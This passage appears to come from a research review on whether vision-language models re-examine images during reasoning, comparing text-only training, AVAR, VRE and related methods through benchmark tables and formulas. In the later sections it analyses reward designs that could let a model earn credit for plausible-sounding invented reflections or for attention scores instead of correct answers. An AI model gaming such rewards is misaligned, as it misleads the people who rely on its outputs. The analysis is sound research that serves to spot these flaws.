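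Replacing the image with a slightly different one would test re-examination more directly than removing it. In the umbrella example, once the model has written that May sales were 45, an experimenter could swap in a chart that shows 70 and recompute the stored vectors so that they contain no trace of the old chart. A model that re-examines the image should point out the conflict or start using 70. If it writes "Let me look at the chart again. Yes, May is 45", the number must have come from its own text. Removing the image can't reveal this, because nothing is left to contradict the model's text. The experiment would also need a control that shows the new chart from the start, to confirm that the model can read 70 correctly.

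## Losses in perception and attempts to teach re-examination of the image

Text-only training leaves the image encoder and connector unchanged, but the trained model often does worse on questions that mainly require seeing. Several groups have tried to prevent these losses by teaching models to re-examine the image while they reason. If a remedy works because of this, the model probably wasn't re-examining the image before. But most remedies change several things at once, so it is hard to establish that re-examination is the reason they work.

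### Lower perception scores after text-only training

VOLD isolates the effect of text-only training because neither of its training stages used images. Bousselham and colleagues compared the trained 3B model with the original and with VLAA-Thinker, which was trained to reason on problems with images. They split the scores on two broad benchmarks, MMStar and MME, into perception and reasoning. HallusionBench tests whether visual illusions or learned assumptions lead a model to wrong answers.

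| Model | MMStar perception | MMStar reasoning | MME perception | MME reasoning | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no further training | 58.4 | 53.5 | 1,564 | 594 | 46.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker (images) | 53.2 | 58.6 | 1,552 | 634 | 44.1 |
| VOLD (text only) | 54.4 | 55.9 | 1,530 | 738 | 49.8 |

VOLD's loss in perception is hard to see in its overall scores. Its MMStar total fell by only 0.7 points, and its MME total rose from 2,157 to 2,268 because the gain in reasoning was much larger than the loss in perception. The loss is also modest. If perception makes up half of MMStar's 1,500 questions, as the totals suggest, the 4-point drop is about 30 questions. The HallusionBench score improved, so by this measure text-only training didn't make the model hallucinate more.

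Bousselham and colleagues blame reasoning-focused training in general, since VLAA-Thinker lost even more than VOLD on MMStar perception. VLAA-Thinker's training data included images, so including them doesn't guarantee protection. But the two models may have lost perception for different reasons, and VOLD lost nearly three times as much as VLAA-Thinker on MME perception. Reinforcement learning on images then raised VOLD's score from 61.9 to 63.4 on MathVista and from 37.9 to 38.7 on MathVerse, but the researchers report no perception scores for that version.

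Wei and colleagues also found that perception got worse during Open Vision Reasoner's text cold start. They say that reinforcement learning with images effectively recovered the loss, though only partially on some tests. On questions asking for descriptions of scientific charts, the finished model scored 73.6, compared with 67.3 for the original. Recovery is plausible because text-only training doesn't change the information in the visual tokens, so the backbone only has to get better at using it. But when Wei and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to perception tasks alone, rewards rose without responses getting longer, which suggests the model was learning to answer directly rather than to check the image at length.

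Training on images after a text cold start doesn't always repair the damage. ReVisual-R1 was trained this way, and in *Long Grounded Thoughts*, Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested its final version on five benchmarks that depend mainly on vision. It scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all of them. The losses ranged from 1.8 points on CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding, to 9.3 on MMVP, which tests visual details that models often confuse.

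Luo and colleagues measured a higher Visual Attention Score for this same version than for the original model. A model can therefore attend more to the image relative to the system prompt and still perceive it less accurately. The two teams used different questions, so the higher attention may have helped with mathematical figures but not with photographs.

### Virgo's data on vision tasks

*LongPerceptualThoughts* reports a larger loss from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Virgo's self-distilled visual traces, rather than on the 5,000 text traces. For comparison, the researchers also trained on 25,000 VLAA-Thinking traces, which DeepSeek-R1 had written from image captions.

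V* Bench contains questions about small details in large images. MMStar-V and MME-RW-V are the vision-focused parts of two broader benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro is text-only.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CV-Bench | V* Bench | MMVP | MMStar-V | MME-RW-V | Average | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.7 | 48.5 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| Prompted to think first | 75.4 | 55.1 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 32.4 | 59.2 | – |
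| Virgo's visual traces | 67.2 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 27.7 | 50.9 | 38.0 |
| VLAA-Thinking | 68.5 | 53.5 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 42.3 | 21.6 |
| *LongPerceptualThoughts*, fine-tuning | 76.1 | 60.5 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 32.3 | 59.9 | 50.8 |
| *LongPerceptualThoughts*, with preference training | 76.6 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 33.5 | 61.9 | 50.2 |

Virgo's visual traces lowered the average by 7.6 points. The researchers suggest that a small model may struggle to learn from much larger teachers, and that reasoning about mathematics may not suit perception tasks. They also found that the trained model wrote unnecessarily long answers.

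The model lost more than perception, since its score on MMLU-Pro, which has no images, also fell by 10 points. Part of the drop may come from the model not answering in the expected format. The scoring program extracted answers by pattern matching, and the VLAA-Thinking model scored 0.5% on multiple-choice questions, far below chance. Writing out some reasoning doesn't seem harmful in itself, because prompting the untrained model to think first slightly raised its average score.

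The evidence for a loss specific to text-only training is therefore weaker than the number of falling scores suggests. VOLD and the Open Vision Reasoner cold start provide direct evidence, but ReVisual-R1's training also included images, and the Virgo data were visual. Losses after both text-only and visual training would make sense if training on reasoning traces from outside sources weakens abilities the backbone already had.

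### Second thoughts added to the model's own reasoning

*LongPerceptualThoughts* was designed to avoid this problem. The researchers began with 500 images that already had detailed written descriptions, and created the traces in three steps:

1. A language model turned each description into multiple-choice questions.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that they later trained, looked at the image and wrote a short chain of reasoning with an answer.
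3. A text-only reasoning model received the description and continued that chain after a cue such as "Wait".

The traces come from a model that read a description of the image but never saw it. Phrases such as "As the description says" were filtered out because they would make no sense to a model that has the image. The second thoughts in these traces can still help teach re-examination. Some traces begin with a wrong answer from the student and end with a correct one. When the student had misread the image, the correction supplies a detail missing from the student's own text, and the student can learn to get that detail from the visual tokens.

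The researchers then used preference training, which makes a better response more likely relative to a worse one. The training favoured a wrong start followed by a correction over the wrong start alone. It also favoured a short correct answer over a longer one, which discourages unnecessary checks.

Acuna and colleagues expanded the approach to more than a million examples. They used the locations of objects in each image to write more varied questions, and combined simple questions about the same image into harder ones. The table compares their results with ReVisual-R1's. RealWorldQA consists of questions about everyday scenes.

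| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* Bench | CV-Bench | MMVP | RealWorldQA | MMStar-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.4 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| ReVisual-R1, final | 68.6 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 56.5 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 63.1 |
| *LongPerceptualThoughts* | 80.6 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Acuna and colleagues, fine-tuning | 79.1 | 80.6 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
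| Acuna and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 81.7 | 83.8 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 68.4 |

The untrained model scores 75.4 on V* Bench in this table but 48.5 in *LongPerceptualThoughts*. Acuna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers in the table, which may explain part of the difference. With their procedure, *LongPerceptualThoughts* improved the score by 5.2 points instead of about 12. The percentages are consistent with a test of 191 questions, so the 5.2-point gain is about 10 more correct answers.

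Training on these traces avoided most of the losses seen in ReVisual-R1, but the traces' references to the image may not be the reason. The traces also start from reasoning generated by the student or a larger model of the same family. Both teams found that reasoning from an outside model, without such a start, tended to make the student worse. The traces also cover ordinary visual questions, while ReVisual-R1's text and image data were mostly about mathematics. Either difference could protect perception without teaching the model to re-examine the image.

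In one example, the trained model appears to re-examine the image. It at first fails to find a partly hidden dog in a V* Bench image, writes that it is getting conflicting information, and then finds the dog. Reinforcement learning without the traces didn't produce this correction. Its results peaked after 10,000 training examples and then declined, whereas a model that had first learned from the traces kept improving with more data.

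### AVAR and its inserted image checks

Luo and colleagues tried to teach re-examination more directly with a method called AVAR (Attention-Guided Visual Anchoring and Reflection). They generated its 30,600 training traces in three steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each image in detail. Qwen3-235B, a text-only reasoning model, then solved the problem from the description, with instructions to reflect and check for errors. Finally, a smaller language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the solution as if the writer were looking at the image, adding phrases such as "look back at the triangle".

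In the last step, Qwen3-32B changed only the style. It was instructed to keep the reasoning, calculations and conclusions unchanged, and to write so that readers couldn't tell the text had been rewritten. In an example from the prompt, "According to description, this is a trapezoid" becomes a remark about the structure of the image. The inserted checks couldn't discover mistakes, because Qwen3-32B couldn't see the image and wasn't allowed to correct anything.

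Luo and colleagues then added two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One rewards attention to the image and the other penalises attention to the system prompt. They gave both the same weight, 0.15, so apart from a small constant the loss is

L = L_text − 0.15 · mean[log(A_img / A_sys)]

where L_text is the ordinary loss on the trace, A_img and A_sys are the average attention weights on the tokens of the image and of the system prompt, and the mean covers all layers and heads. This is close to training the model on the logarithm of the Visual Attention Score. A higher score after this stage therefore confirms that the optimisation worked, but says little about whether the model sees better. Like the score, the loss also treats every part of the image alike.

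The last stage was reinforcement learning on 17,900 problems with images. The total reward for a response was

reward = accuracy + 0.3 · visual + 0.1 · format

For correct answers, the visual term is the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the system prompt, averaged over the response; it is zero for wrong answers. The printed formula does not cap this term. If the ratio is about 14, close to the model's attention score before this stage, the visual term adds about 4 to the reward, while a correct answer adds only 1.

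| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse, all in image | HallusionBench | MMStar | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Average | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.2 | 25.2 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 38.3 | 49.1 | 7.5 |
| Rewritten traces | 70.6 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 55.3 | 61.1 | 55.2 | 38.7 | 51.0 | 10.1 |
| With attention losses | 72.0 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 13.8 |
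| With reinforcement learning and visual reward | 74.7 | 37.4 | 50.4 | 59.5 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 18.9 |

The rewritten traces alone raised the average by 1.9 points, mainly through gains on MathVision and HallusionBench. MMMU fell by 2.9 points, as it had for Virgo's 7B model. Adding the attention losses brought MMMU back to its original level and raised every other score a little. This is the best evidence for the method, because the traces were the same with and without the attention losses. On MathVerse, however, the attention losses added only 0.5 points. The 2.9-point gain that Luo and colleagues mention at this stage is relative to the untrained model.

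Half of the total gain came in the last stage, which introduced reinforcement learning and the visual reward together. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reward keeps the model from returning to text-only reasoning. But reinforcement learning without the visual reward might have worked equally well on the same problems, and the ablation didn't test this.

They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model from a different family. The average rose from 37.2 to 43.2 with the traces, to 44.0 with the attention losses and to 46.7 at the end. Here the traces produced nearly two thirds of the gain, and the attention losses added less than a point.

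### Reflections on the model's own misreadings

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, published in March 2026, had a model create its own corrections while it could see the image. They call the method Visual Re-Examination, or VRE. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first answered each question eight times. The researchers discarded questions that it never got right, then gave the model its own earlier reasoning along with the image and asked it to look again. The instructions depended on the earlier answers:

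- If all eight answers were correct, the model had to add supporting details.
- If only some were correct and this one was wrong, it had to find and fix the mistake.
- If only some were correct and this one was right, it had to verify the important details.

They kept the responses that ended with the correct answer and fine-tuned the model on about 80,000 of them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 60,000 questions, followed by a short second round of fine-tuning that included problems that had previously been too hard.

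| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* Bench | ChartQA | OCRBench v2, English | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.4 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.2 | 49.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reflections | 80.1 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 69.2 | 49.6 |
| With reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 88.7 | 62.1 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| With second fine-tuning | 84.3 | 88.8 | 62.6 | 71.2 | 53.1 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with finding details, reading charts and reading text, but it raised the MathVerse score by only 0.4 points. Lv and colleagues conclude that it taught the model to start a visual check but not to correct deeper errors in logic. Reinforcement learning raised the score by another 2.9 points, which they credit to a reward for useful reflections. They don't report a run without that reward, so the gain may have come from the new problems and the ordinary reward for correct answers. A third of the new problems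 came from the project that created V* Bench, which makes the improvement on that benchmark less surprising.

The reflection reward has a more basic weakness. A text-only language model decides whether each reflection has found new visual information, and its prompt says outright that it can't see the image. A plausible invention can therefore earn the same credit as a correct observation. The weights are 0.6 for a correct answer, 0.4 for an approved reflection and 0.4 for format, where a meaningless reflection scores −2. So a correct answer with a meaningless reflection earns

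0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · (−2) = −0.2

while a wrong answer with a convincing reflection earns 0.4. Under these rules, the model has a strong incentive to write a reflection that sounds informative even when it has nothing to add.

Lv and colleagues also classified reflections in 100 responses per benchmark. Reflections that added nothing were fairly common after fine-tuning and almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. But the reward had penalised reflections that read as empty, so this drop was likely whether or not the model was seeing more in the image. Performance also collapsed after about 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

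Their attention plots are more persuasive. In the untrained model, attention to the visual tokens fades as the answer gets longer, but in the trained model it rises again during the reflection. In one example, the model first attends mainly to the background and gives the wrong colour for a dustpan. During the reflection, its attention concentrates on the dustpan and it corrects the colour, as one would expect if it were re-examining the image. Still, these are selected examples, and the model wasn't trained on text alone.

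In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) also say that imitation mainly taught their model the structure of self-correction. They fine-tuned it on traces that alternate between solving, verifying and correcting, but say this might not make it prefer sound reasoning over reasoning that only looks plausible. They therefore added preference training, in which a stronger vision-language model ranked responses partly by the quality of their checks. Such a judge can in principle compare a check with the image, but Lv and colleagues' judge cannot.

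### Whether a model learns to look or only to write the phrase

The words after an inserted phrase determine what it can teach. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting each word of the trace, so it encourages looking only where the image makes the next word easier to predict. For a word yₜ, the benefit of having the image x is

benefit(t) = log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

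where q is the question. In the umbrella example, suppose a training trace correctly gives May sales as 35 and later adds "Let me look at the chart again. Yes, May is 35." The model can copy the second 35 from the first, so the benefit is close to zero and the phrase teaches no looking. If the trace first gives 45 and then corrects it to 35, copying gives the wrong number and the benefit is large.

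AVAR's traces probably contain both kinds of check. A detail that first appears after "look back at the triangle" could teach the vision-language model to consult the image at that point. But the reasoning model had the full description from the start, so it only needed to correct a misreading when it had misread the description itself. *LongPerceptualThoughts* and VRE are designed to include mistakes followed by corrections, so they are better suited to teaching re-examination.

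It is unclear whether the finished AVAR model re-examines the image in its example output. The problem is to find the shaded area in a figure with seven equal circles. The model writes "check the image again" and calculates the radius of the large outer circle, which it never needs. It then counts half of each of two small circles as shaded, which makes one full circle. After "Wait, let me look more carefully", it specifies that these are the right halves. This may be a new detail from the image, but it doesn't change the answer.

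In a clearer example, from VRE, the problem states that a chord is 10 units long and that the angle opposite it on the circle is 45°, and asks for the diameter. The model begins with a radius of 5, then writes "Upon re-examining the image" and works out that the angle at the centre is 90°. After the last round of fine-tuning, it also states that a radius of 5 would contradict the Pythagorean theorem, and gets the correct answer of 10√2. Although the wording describes a visual check, both given values were in the question, and the correction came from verbal reflection on the geometry.

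AVAR's second step already produces every trace without the inserted phrases, which would make a simple ablation possible. Researchers could train one model on these traces and another on the rewritten ones, using the same images. The reasoning would be identical, so any difference in scores would come from the phrases. A third set of traces could include "let me check again" without mentioning the image, to separate the effect of pausing from that of referring to the image. Luo and colleagues instead compared their traces with three other public datasets, which gave average scores between 44.6 and 48.1, but those datasets also differ in their problems and teachers.

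A higher benchmark score for the rewritten traces wouldn't show when the model looks at the image. The attention score can't show this either, because it covers only the prompt. Replacing the image just after the model writes the phrase would be a more direct test.

Lv and colleagues tried to measure new information directly. They calculated how unpredictable each reflection was by averaging −log p over its tokens. The result was 1.08 for their model and 0.66 for Semantic-back, another model trained to look back at the image. They take the higher value as a sign of new visual evidence. But an invented detail is also hard to predict, and if the calculation includes the image, a detail the model sees clearly should be easy to predict. Comparing how predictable the same reflection is with and without the image, as in the formula above, would avoid both problems.

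### What the remedies imply about text-only training

The gains from these methods suggest that the original models re-examined the image too rarely or not very well, but don't show that they were unable to do it. In preliminary experiments, Lv and colleagues found that a suitable prompt could make models attend to the image again late in an answer. Training may therefore strengthen an existing ability, just as training on long text traces seems to do for reasoning.

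AVAR and VRE both started from models that had no text-only training, so it is harder to draw conclusions about such training from their results. A text cold start might already teach some of the same behaviour. Researchers could test this by applying the same remedy to an ordinary model and to one with a text cold start. If the cold-started model gained just as much, the text traces probably hadn't taught it to re-examine the image. A much smaller gain would suggest that they had, provided the model still had room to improve.

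For now, the best available comparison is between ReVisual-R1 and VRE, which started from the same model. ReVisual-R1's text cold start raised its score on the image-only version of MathVerse by 13.2 points, but the finished model lost 6.8 points on V* Bench. Fine-tuning on VRE's reflections raised the V* Bench score by 3.7 points and the MathVerse score by only 0.4. The two kinds of training appear to teach different skills, and long text traces don't seem to teach a model to find small details in a picture.

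This comparison isn't controlled, because the training questions differed and ReVisual-R1's loss on V* Bench may have come partly from its later stages. None of these studies compares the remedies with a text-only cold start on equal amounts of data. Luo and colleagues' traces begin as written descriptions and text-only solutions, so they could have made this comparison by training one model on that text and another on the same solutions with the images.
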